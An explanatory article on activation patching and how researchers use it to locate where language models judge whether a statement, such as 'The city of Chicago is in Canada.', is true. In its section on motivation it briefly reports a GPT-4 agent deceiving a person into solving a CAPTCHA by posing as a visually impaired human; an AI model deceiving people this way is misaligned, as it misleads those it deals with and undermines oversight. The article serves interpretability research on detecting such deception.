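# Activation patching to locate where language models compute whether a statement is true

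## Tokens, layers and the question of where truth is computed

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes, puts them into a second run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes. Several groups have used the technique to study where language models compute whether a statement is true. For example, a large language model asked to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." will usually answer, correctly, that it is false. To do this, it has to combine what it has stored about Chicago with what the sentence claims, somewhere between the first word of the statement and the model's answer.

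The place where a language model computes something can be described fairly exactly, by token position and layer. The model first cuts its text into a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and the full stop make one token each, the Chicago sentence has eight positions. At each position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a fixed series of steps called layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of the vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and gives GPT-3, a 2020 model, as an example with 96 layers. In a model of that depth, eight tokens produce 768 vectors, not counting the starting ones. The model might first represent the statement as false in any of these vectors, in several at once, or only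 later, when it processes the question that follows.

### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers all do the same two things. In simplified form, one layer changes the vector h at one position like this:

h_next = h + attention output + MLP output

The plus signs matter a good deal. A layer doesn't replace the vector with a new one; it adds something to it. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the starting vector for that token plus everything that twenty layers have added at that position. Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream, and they describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its results to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it by adding the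 opposite. The value of the residual stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and hidden states are the main thing that patching experiments copy from run to run. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave it out too, since for a given input it mostly changes how much weight each contribution carries.)

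The attention output comes from a set of attention heads working in parallel. A head at the position of "Canada" computes a weight for that position and for each position before it, blends information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "Canada". Which positions a head takes information from is separable from what information it copies. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that acts on the stream after attention. It applies the same transformation at every position, using only the information at that position. Barez and colleagues summarise that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. In the Chicago sentence, the city and the country are at different positions, so only attention can bring them together.

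Attention in these models also lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The models are trained to predict the next token, and a position that could look ahead would have access to the token it is meant to predict. The hidden state at "Chicago" is therefore identical, at every layer, whether the sentence goes on to name Canada or the United States, so it cannot encode whether the statement is false. It may well contain facts about Chicago. At "in" the model is already predicting what comes next, and the state may already contain the right country before the wrong one appears. "Canada" is the first position at which the sentence can contradict the facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reflects this in its notation, which splits "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into an opening part that leaves the matter undecided and the closing "Latvia.", which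 settles it.

Even at "Canada", the statement may not be over. The text could continue "according to a misprinted atlas", which would make it a different statement, possibly a true one. The full stop itself carries almost no meaning, but its position is the first where attention can draw on both the whole statement and the punctuation that ends it.

The text that asks for the verdict, such as "This statement is:", follows the full stop. The model computes its answer from the last hidden state at the last position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that information about a text can pass first into the positions of the question that follows it, or the last position can retrieve it directly from the text, at any layer. The architecture therefore rules out only the positions before "Canada". A model could determine whether the statement is true at the country name or at the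 full stop, or it could carry the city and the country forward separately and compare them only after the question appears. All three methods would produce the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used.

### What "truth" means in these experiments

"Truth" needs a definition here because a model can be right or wrong in several largely unrelated ways. Marks and Tegmark (2023), whose dataset of city statements recurs in much of this research, use the word in *The Geometry of Truth* to mean the truth or falsehood of a declarative factual statement. They include only simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements. For their city dataset, they took cities of more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each. The simplicity matters because a model that never learned where a city is cannot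 compute whether a statement about its location is false. A search for where the model computes this would then find nothing, simply because the model lacked the fact.

The definition excludes correct question answering, sincerity and compliance. Marks and Tegmark do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as a statement with a truth value, even though the answer is correct. Someone who says "I like that plan" while disliking it is being deceptive about an opinion, but no fact about the world makes the sentence false in the relevant sense. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and places Paris in Egypt has complied, but its statement is still false. Separating compliance from truth is especially important for patching because the experiments measure a verdict, which an instruction can reverse without changing the facts.

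Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a limitation of the definition. True statements this simple are also widely believed, including by educated people, so an experiment on them cannot distinguish a representation of truth from a representation of common belief. It can better distinguish truth from likelihood if it includes negated statements. For plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with log probability under Llama-2-70B, a model Meta released in 2023. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", France is the country the model rates most likely, which makes the statement false. An internal signal that tracked only how expected the words were would therefore fail on the negated statements.

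### Reading a state and changing it

To look for truth inside a model, a researcher can collect the hidden states it produces for many true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on statements outside its training data, the states contain information about truth. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate.

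The weakness of probes is that they are separate systems from the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the approach, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses the information that the probe has found. High probe accuracy cannot answer this, as a small invented network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu and colleagues, shows. The network takes three digits and outputs their sum, computing three internal numbers along the way. For the input 2, 3, 4, these are 5 (the sum of the first two digits), 9 (the sum of all three) and 4 (the third digit), and the output is 9. The output depends only on the second internal number, so changing the 5 to 500 would not affect it. Yet a probe on the first internal number recovers the sum of the first two digits perfectly, which could easily lead a researcher to conclude that the network adds two digits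 and then adds the third.

Something similar happens in real models. Laubrock gave negated geographic statements to six language models before their post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. He scored both probes and answers on a scale where 0 means no ability to separate true from false and 4.54 is the highest possible score. Probes reached 4.54 in every model, but the answers of OLMo 2 7B scored only 0.80, and those of Apertus 8B scored −0.88, which means they tended to rank false statements above true ones. In both models, the information was present at the position from which the model produces its answer, but the answers barely reflected it or tended to reverse it. This doesn't happen in every model, since Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B judged the same statements perfectly, but the probe results alone could not have distinguished those two models from the two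 that failed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe relies on with those the model uses to answer. They took a probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that instructed the model to answer deceptively, and broke the hidden state down into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe's weights aligned with them, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False was to them. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing a matching number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So the probe had picked up some of the features the model uses, along with many it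 hardly uses.

Patching can also reveal an effect where probes find little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared the two methods on the same states of a small vision transformer trained to count shapes in an image. In the middle layers, copying the state of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the count from such states. In the last layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the states had no effect. A twelve-layer counting model differs greatly from a language model judging sentences about cities, but the result shows that a weak probe result does not prove a state is unimportant.

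Probes can still be useful. In one experiment covered in Belinkov's review, researchers erased grammatical information that probes had found, and the model's performance did not necessarily suffer much. In another, researchers used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's states, and the model got better at agreement, so the probe had evidently found something the model relied on. Researchers could tell these cases apart because they changed the model's state and observed the effect on its output, which activation patching does systematically.

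### From drug trials to sentences about cities

The idea of patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect. In the textbook example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug acts on the illness both directly and through the aspirin (the mediator), and an analyst wants to separate the two effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

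Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures became 2.4% and 31.5%. To find out how much of this change passed through one component, they kept "nurse" in the input, set that component to the value it takes when the input is "man", and measured how much the pronoun probabilities changed. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of conditions, so they can observe the effect of a change directly. A clinical trial has to estimate a drug's effect by comparing groups, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

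In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the approach to map the positions and layers where a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran a prompt about the Space Needle normally, ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the name, and then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single hidden state to its value from the normal run. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers were also influential, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there.

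Meng and colleagues proposed from this that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. Later work has complicated this account. The title of one 2026 paper states its conclusion: *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

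Recalling a fact is also a different task from judging a statement. In the Space Needle experiment, the model has to supply the city. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the country is already given, and the model has to detect that it is wrong. Random noise works poorly for studying this second task because it corrupts the city's name without making the statement true. Researchers now mostly compare two ordinary prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the prompts can be chosen to differ in only one respect, so that a patch traces only that difference. Marks and Tegmark's pair changes only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the statement true.

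A map of this kind helps researchers choose which of a model's hundreds or thousands of hidden states to read when they want to find out whether it represents a statement as true, regardless of its output. Marks and Tegmark motivate this with a case that OpenAI documented, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a human with impaired vision, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. Such notes will not always reveal a deception, so researchers can also look at the hidden states. A state at "Chicago" comes too early to be useful, and a state just before the answer may come too late, since it may hold little more than the next word of the output, which would be the wrong word if the model had been instructed to lie. The useful state would lie in between, after the model has evaluated the statement and before it has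 selected an answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore used patching to choose a state, and trained their probes only on that state.

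## How patching between a true and a false statement works

To map the hidden states of Llama-2, Marks and Tegmark began with a prompt containing three statements. A true statement about Tokyo was followed by TRUE, and a false one about Hanoi was followed by FALSE. The prompt ended with the third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Researchers call this a few-shot prompt because it gives the model a few solved examples before the real question. Without the examples, a raw language model could continue with other phrases, such as "a common misconception", and researchers would have no fixed pair of words whose probabilities they could compare.

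### The procedure

1. Write the prompt in two versions, one with a true final statement and one with a false final statement. The versions must have the same number of tokens and should differ only in the subject of that statement, such as "Toronto" and "Chicago".
2. Run the model on the true version and store the hidden state at every position after every layer. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the false version without interfering, and record how strongly it favours TRUE or FALSE.
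4. Run the false version again, as the receiving run. At one chosen position and layer, overwrite the hidden state with the stored state from the same position and layer of the source run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
5. Record how strongly the model now favours TRUE or FALSE.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other combination of position and layer.

The two statements must have the same number of tokens because step 4 pairs states by position. If "Toronto" took two tokens and "Chicago" one, every later state would be off by one position, and a patch meant for the full stop would insert the state for "Canada".

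A patch directly changes a single vector. All the other states in that layer still come from the false statement, so the later layers receive a mixture of states from both statements. After a patch at the full stop, for example, attention heads can read a full-stop state from the sentence about Toronto, while the state at the city's position still comes from the sentence about Chicago. The experiment measures how much the patched state changes the answer.

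### Verdict score and recovery

The number to record in steps 3 and 5 is the verdict score:

verdict score = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

The probabilities are those the model gives to its next token. At a score of 0, the two answers are equally likely. At +3, TRUE is about 20 times as likely as FALSE, and at −4, FALSE is about 55 times as likely as TRUE. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the procedure to compare models before and after post-training. It writes the score equivalently as the logarithm of P(TRUE)/P(FALSE). The score also equals the difference between the two logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Much of the literature therefore calls it the logit difference.

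A verdict score of, say, +1.6 means little without the scores of the two unpatched runs. Recovery, R, puts it on a common scale:

R = (patched − false) / (true − false)

Here "false" and "true" are the verdict scores of the unpatched runs, and "patched" is the score after the patch. In an invented example, the false run scores −4, the true run scores +3, and a patch at the full stop gives +1.6. The patch closes 5.6 of the 7-point gap between the unpatched runs, so R = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. The verdict flips from FALSE to TRUE when the score rises above zero, which in this example happens at any R above 4/7, or about 0.57.

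*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises the logit difference in the same way. The subtraction also removes any bias a model has towards one answer regardless of the statement, because that bias adds the same amount to all three scores. Such biases can be large. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda reports that GPT-2 Small favours the name John over Mary by about 1 unit for reasons unrelated to the sentence, when the whole difference under study was only about 3.

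R usually lies between 0 and 1. A negative value means that the patch made the model more confident that the statement was false. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why R can also exceed 1. It proves that copying every position of one layer at once gives an R of exactly 1, because everything the model computes afterwards then depends only on source states. Copying just the last position after the last layer also gives exactly 1, because that state alone determines the answer. But patching a single position in the middle of the network leaves the model with a mixture of states that neither statement would produce, and this mixture can push the score beyond that of the source run. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, copying the states of an adjective and a verb between two short texts of opposite sentiment moved the output about 120% of the way. This happened in only one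 of the seven models in that experiment, so an R above 1 is unusual, but it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Reading the heat map

Researchers usually plot the results as a heat map, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. The colour of each cell shows the recovery or the verdict score. Anyone who knows the architecture can predict much of the heat map before running the experiment.

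Cells before the changed word must show no effect. The two prompts are identical up to that word, and later words cannot affect earlier states, so the patch replaces each state with an identical one. An effect there would indicate a bug in the code.

Patching the changed word in the earliest layers must have almost the full effect. Before the first layer, replacing the state for "Chicago" with the state for "Toronto" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so R is 1. A few layers later, R should still be close to 1 because little information about the city has reached other positions. Patching the last position must also have almost the full effect in the final layers, where its state nearly determines the answer. Nanda calls these results unsurprising. The interesting part of a map is between these two regions, where it shows which positions the information passes through from the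 changed word to the end of the prompt, and in which layers it moves.

The patching results for the Chicago sentence would depend on how the model judges it. If attention carried information about the city straight from its own position to the colon at the end of the prompt, the cells at the country, the full stop and the words "This statement is" would stay near zero in every layer. Nanda found a direct jump of this kind in GPT-2 Small on another task, finishing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The effect of patching appeared at the second mention of a name until about layer 7, then moved directly to the final token. If a model instead evaluates the statement at the full stop, patches there should recover a large share of the score over a band of layers. The band would begin once the full stop has received the relevant information and end once later positions have copied the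 information they use, because patching the full stop after that would be too late to affect the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched state contains the results of all the earlier computation in the source run. A strong effect in one cell therefore does not mean that the model did the computation in that layer. For example, a state copied from layer 15 may contain a result that the model computed in layer 11. The effect also does not show what the model does with the information. Nanda says his own map tracks where the identity of a name moves, and that several different mechanisms could produce the same map. The state at a full stop with an R of 0.8 could encode that the statement is true, or only the name of the city, which the model uses in a later comparison.

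Multi-token city names and the choice of colour scale can also make a map misleading. When a city name takes several tokens, as many do, patching one of them, even before the first layer, produces a hybrid name instead of the other city, so the full effect may not appear in any single cell. For their colour scale, Du and colleagues divide the range between the lowest and highest average score on a map into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to 0, and give the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. A cell 40% of the way up the range therefore looks as blank as a cell at the bottom. This scale makes the strongest locations easy to compare between models, but it hides moderate effects that a plot of R would show.

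### The number of runs, and a shortcut

If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the Chicago statement and "This statement is:" together take up 12 positions. Skipping the three before "Chicago" leaves nine. In a 40-layer model such as Llama-2-13B, one pair of statements then requires 9 × 40 = 360 patched runs, plus the two unpatched ones. For 238 pairs, the number Du and colleagues used for city statements with one of their models, the total would be about 86,000 runs.

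With prompts this short, that is a manageable amount of computing. The number of runs grows quickly when researchers patch smaller parts of the model. Llama-2-13B has 40 attention heads in each layer, so patching every head at every relevant position would take 14,400 runs per pair, and patching individual neurons would take far more. According to *AtP* (2024), the largest models may have billions of places to patch.

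Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It relies on the gradient, which gives, for each number in a hidden state, how fast the verdict score would change if that number changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. The estimate for a patch is

estimated change in score = (h_true − h_false) · g

where h_true and h_false are the states in the source and receiving runs, g is the gradient of the verdict score in the false run, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. As an invented example with only two numbers, let h_true be (2, 1), h_false (1, 3) and g (0.5, −0.2). The difference between the states is (1, −2), and the estimate is 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 0.9. An actual patch would insert the new state and measure the score. Attribution patching assumes that the score responds along a straight line all the way from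 one state to the other.

A single backward pass, which developers also use to train models, computes the gradients for all states. One run on each statement and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate every patch for a pair. Nanda calculates that patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL, with a 100-token prompt, would take about 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to connections between components and averages the estimates over many pairs of prompts.

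Attribution patching works worst for the hidden states that truth maps use. When Nanda compared it with real patching in GPT-2 Small, its estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad for whole residual-stream states. A head's output is a small part of the stream, so replacing it is a small change that a straight line approximates reasonably well. Replacing a whole hidden state is a large change, and layer normalisation, which rescales the whole stream, makes the response even less linear. It therefore makes sense to use real patching for a map of hidden states, and to keep attribution patching for any later search among heads and neurons. Nanda recommends attribution patching for that kind of exploration, with real patches to check the most promising results.

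*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in these estimates to curvature in the rest of the network, meaning the way the layers after the patch respond. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself, which is almost unrelated to it (a correlation of 0.04), and they gave errors above 750%, worse than leaving the estimate uncorrected. Zhang and Wang instead compute the curvature of the full network along the direction of the patch, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They then divide the resulting correction by the original estimate. A ratio near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the components whose estimates are doubtful. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five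 steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

An option that takes less computing time is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. They measured a sample of components exactly, took the median error, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

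### Building the pairs

The map from one pair of statements can be atypical, since a model may have learned much more about one city than another. Researchers therefore average over many pairs, but the average is meaningful only if each token position plays the same role in every pair. Du and colleagues found the most common token pattern in each dataset and discarded every statement that did not fit it. For the cities dataset, the pattern was "The city of", a name of exactly three tokens, "is in", a country of exactly one token, and a full stop. About a third to a half of each dataset remained.

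They then paired each true statement with a false one that had the same object but a different subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Seattle is in France." They reused false statements when the suitable ones ran out, and dropped a true statement if no suitable false one existed. With Llama-3.1-8B, this produced 238 pairs for the cities and 25 for Spanish translations. Models from different families split words differently, so the pairs also depend on the model. With Mistral-7B, the same method produced 229 and 11. An average over only 11 pairs is fairly sensitive to peculiarities of individual words.

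Du and colleagues placed four solved examples before each statement, two true and two false. They used the same four throughout a dataset but shuffled them for each pair, so that the average result would not depend on a single ordering. A model might, for instance, tend to repeat the last label in the prompt. Both statements in a pair had the examples in the same order. Otherwise the two prompts would differ before the statement began, and a patch would transfer that difference as well as the one under study.

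The model also has to be able to do the task. One version of Mistral-7B in the study gave TRUE an average probability of 78% after false statements containing "not" about Spanish words. Patching almost any state, even a useless one, therefore appeared to produce the answer TRUE, and the resulting map did not resemble the original model's. Recovery is a share of the gap between the true and false runs, so it means little when that gap is this small. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guard against this by analysing a model only if it answers at least 85% of the unpatched prompts correctly, and by dropping any item for which it answers a source prompt incorrectly.

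Pairs that differ in the subject are much better than pairs that differ in the object for finding out whether the activations at the end of a statement hold more than the words there. Suppose the pair were "The city of Toronto is in Canada." and "The city of Toronto is in Japan." The prompts would be identical until the country, so patching at Toronto would have no effect, although the model cannot judge the statement without knowing where Toronto is. Patching at the country would have almost the full effect in the early layers simply because that is the changed word. Since the country is also the last word of the statement, a researcher could not easily tell whether a patch there had carried over a judgement or just the word "Canada". When only the subject changes, the country is the same in both prompts, so any effect at its position must come from information that attention has brought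 in from the city.

Du and colleagues had one dataset in which most pairs differed in the object, a set of facts from the data used to fine-tune some of their models. Its sentences had no common pattern, so they sorted the positions into three groups (the tokens that differed, the last token of the prompt, and everything else) and averaged within each. This was enough to compare models, but it could not have revealed a special role for the full stop, because the third group averaged it with positions where patching has no effect by construction.

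Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of changed word can matter, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. GPT-2 Small has three well-studied heads that copy the right name into the answer. When the researchers changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching found at most one of these heads. When they changed the first mentions of both names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Patching doesn't detect a component that does the same thing in both prompts, even if it matters in both.

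Even a well-built true/false pair changes both whether the statement is true and which word the model should output, so a patch near the end of the network might transfer only the word TRUE. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two in a related task, where the prompt told the model to output one word if a number was greater than 5 and another word otherwise. In some source prompts, they swapped the two words in the rule. Patching in a state from a swapped prompt would then produce one answer if the state carried the result of the test and the other if it carried the output word. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches at the last position transferred the result of the test in layers 20 to 22 and the output word from layer 23 on. If they had used only the ordinary rule, patches in both ranges would have looked equally successful.

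### True into false, or false into true

The procedure above copies states from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, which tests whether a state is sufficient to change the verdict to TRUE. The experiment can also copy states from the false run into the true run. Heimersheim and Nanda treat that as a test of whether a state is necessary for the original answer, and they stress that the two directions can give very different maps of which states matter.

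Patching in only one direction can miss important states entirely. For example, a model might store its judgement at both the country and the full stop, and answer TRUE if either copy encodes "true". Inserting one true state into the false run then flips the answer, so both positions appear on the map. Inserting one false state into the true run changes nothing, because the other copy is intact, so that map is blank. If the model instead answers TRUE only when both copies encode "true", the two maps are reversed, because one false state is enough to flip the true run but one true state is not enough to flip the false run.

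Patching a state from the false statement into the run on the true one removes the information that the statement is true, but it also supplies the information that it is false. FALSE is just as definite an answer as TRUE, so the patch tests in part whether the state is sufficient for the answer FALSE. Nanda describes the same symmetry for prompts where the right answer is one of two names, and finds the idea of necessity easier to apply when the second prompt contains an unrelated name and no longer poses the task. Ablation, which replaces a state with zeros or with its average over many texts, comes closer to pure removal, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it tends to leave the model with more unnatural internal states than a patch from a matched prompt does.

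Tests of necessity can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving only about 30% visible.

### A matched statement or random noise

The noise method that Meng and colleagues used for the Space Needle has the advantage of needing no second statement, and so no matching of tokens. Zhang and Nanda tested whether it gives the same results as substituting another subject. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, corrupted the subject using each method, and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in groups of five layers. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with substituted subjects. Across different group sizes, the peak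 with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with substitution.

Their explanation is that noise damages more than the fact in question. On the task with two names, the heads that copy the answer normally directed 58% of their attention to the right name. After a substitution, they behaved the same way with the roles of the names reversed. After noise, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored an earlier group of heads that guides this choice, the model fully recovered its performance after a substitution, but only about half of it after noise. Patching in a noisy run may therefore partly measure the repair of damage that the noise itself caused.

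Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't dismiss every result obtained with noise. Substitution gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic problems. They recommend substitution wherever a matching prompt exists, and one nearly always exists for true and false statements.

### Log probability, probability or flip rate

A researcher could also record the probability of TRUE or count how often a patch flips the verdict. The choice of measure can change which states appear important. Probability does not change evenly with the verdict score. If TRUE and FALSE are the only likely answers, raising the score from −4 to −2 adds 10 percentage points to the probability of TRUE, while raising it from −1 to +1 adds 46. Two states that move the score equally far can therefore have very different effects on probability, depending on the starting score. When Zhang and Nanda compared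 tokens within subject names, using substituted subjects, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

Probability also can't fall below zero. At a score of −4, TRUE has a probability of about 2%, so a patch that pushes the model further toward FALSE can lower it by 2 percentage points at most. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a head known to work against the correct answer. The correct name had an average probability of only 3% in the unpatched run, so it could fall very little.

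Flip rates are easy to understand, but they record only whether a patch crosses the threshold. With the invented scores used earlier, a patch with an R of 0.5 would count as a failure and one with an R of 0.6 as a complete success. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploring a model, because it captures partial effects and because components contribute to it roughly linearly. They consider yes-or-no measures better suited to a final check of a finished explanation.

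The verdict score can also be misleading, because a patch that breaks the model's output, leaving no preference between the two answers, brings the score to 0. In the invented example, this would count as a recovery of 0.57, even though the patch conveyed nothing about truth. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer separately to see whether TRUE has become more likely or FALSE has only become less likely.

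Thavarasa and Sukumar address this problem with a "label-mass gate". They count a patch as a flip only if the two possible answers together still have a probability of at least 0.30. This excludes patches that scatter the probability over unrelated words, even if the "right" answer ranks above the other one. To test the gate, they patched in random vectors of a realistic size. With the gate in place, the apparent flips from these vectors fell to about 2%. They also report R beside the flip rate and run the experiment in both directions. R doesn't include the gate, so a large recovery needs the same check on the total probability of the two answers.

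### One layer or several

Some studies restore several neighbouring layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues did with MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for groups of five and 1.59 times for groups of ten. The layers may do something jointly that none can do alone, or restoring them together may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the peak reflects the whole group, and a map made this way can make the effect look more localized than it is in any single layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and trying groups only if the individual effects are small.

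Researchers mapping where a model computes whether a statement is true have less need to patch layers in groups, because replacing one hidden state already replaces what all the layers up to that point have added at that position.

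## The three groups of states found in Llama-2

Later patching work on truth starts from the map that Marks and Tegmark made of Llama-2-13B. Their paper first came out in 2023, and the map for the Chicago statement appears in the 2024 revision. Meta has since replaced Llama-2 with newer models, but the questions raised by the map are still current.

The receiving run used their prompt about Tokyo, Hanoi and Chicago, and the source run used the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They recorded the verdict score after each patch without converting it to recovery, so a higher number on their map means the model leaned more towards TRUE.

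The states with a clear effect fell into three groups. Group (a) lies over the name of the city, group (b) over the end-of-statement positions ("Canada" and the full stop), and group (c) over the colon at the end of the prompt.

### Why each effect appears and fades

A patch in group (a) replaces what the model has computed about Chicago with what it has computed about Toronto. In the lowest layers, this is nearly the same as changing the city's name in the prompt, so the model's true-or-false output changes. Marks and Tegmark therefore think these states encode the model's representation of the city.

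In higher layers, the effect disappears even though the states for Chicago and Toronto still differ, because a patch at the city can influence only what other positions read from it in later layers. Take a hypothetical case where attention at the end of the statement reads the city's state only in layers 9 and 12. A patch after layer 7 changes both readings and has its full effect. A patch after layer 10 changes only the reading in layer 12, so the later layers receive information about both Chicago and Toronto. A patch after layer 12 has no effect because no later layer reads the city's state.

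A patch in group (b) replaces the state at "Canada" or at the full stop. This has no effect in the lowest layers, because these tokens are the same in both statements and attention has not yet brought in anything that depends on the city. In the 2023 version, which used a different pair of statements, group (b) covered layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers. In the 2024 version, its last layer is 15.

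After the band ends, the information may still be present at the full stop, where a probe might find it in layer 20. But by then later positions have already received the information they use, so patching the full stop is too late to change the output.

Patching the states in group (c), at the colon, has no effect in layers before information about the statement reaches that position. In later layers, patching replaces the result the model has computed so far about whether the statement is true. This effect lasts through the final layer because the model computes its answer from the colon's state there.

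Marks and Tegmark also checked what the states in group (c) contain. The last step in a language model, the decoder head, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When they applied this step directly to the group (c) states, skipping the remaining layers, the highest scores went to tokens like "true", "True" and "TRUE". Since the solved examples in the prompt use only capitals, the other spellings suggest that some of these states encode which answer to give before the model has determined how to write it.

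The three bands cannot have a gap between them. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that copying a whole layer from the source run always gives a recovery of exactly 1, so the difference between the two statements must be present somewhere at every layer. When the city's position stops affecting the output, other positions must already hold the information the model uses. Patching one position at a time can still miss this information if it is divided among several positions, since each might have little effect alone.

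That caution applies to the parts of the map outside the three groups. Marks and Tegmark identify no group over "is in". At "in", the model is already predicting what comes next, and it could in principle assess the statement by comparing the country that follows with the one it predicted. If its answer depended mainly on that prediction, replacing the state at "in" should have changed the answer. They also identify no group over "This statement is", which suggests that the information moves more or less directly from the end of the statement to the colon.

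### The argument that group (b) holds the truth value

The group (b) states are at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, which suggests that they hold information about the whole statement. They also influence whether the model outputs TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark therefore hypothesise that these states store a representation of the statement's truth.

At the full stop, the next token is "This", from the question, and the model doesn't have to produce TRUE or FALSE until four tokens later. A state there that affects the verdict is therefore more likely to describe the statement than to be an early form of the answer. However, the model could still compute a label in advance, because the two solved examples show which question follows.

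The patching experiment shows where the states are and that they affect the verdict, but it cannot by itself confirm the hypothesis that they represent truth. The decoder head gave Marks and Tegmark some independent evidence about what the group (c) states contain, but for group (b) they had only the patching results.

A model that never evaluates the statement at the full stop could produce the same map. Suppose the state at the full stop contained only the fact that the city is in the United States, and the model compared this with "Canada" at the colon. Copying in the full-stop state from the Toronto statement would change the stored country to Canada, so the comparison would succeed and the model would answer TRUE. The patch would have moved a fact about the city, and the model would not have computed the truth value before the colon.

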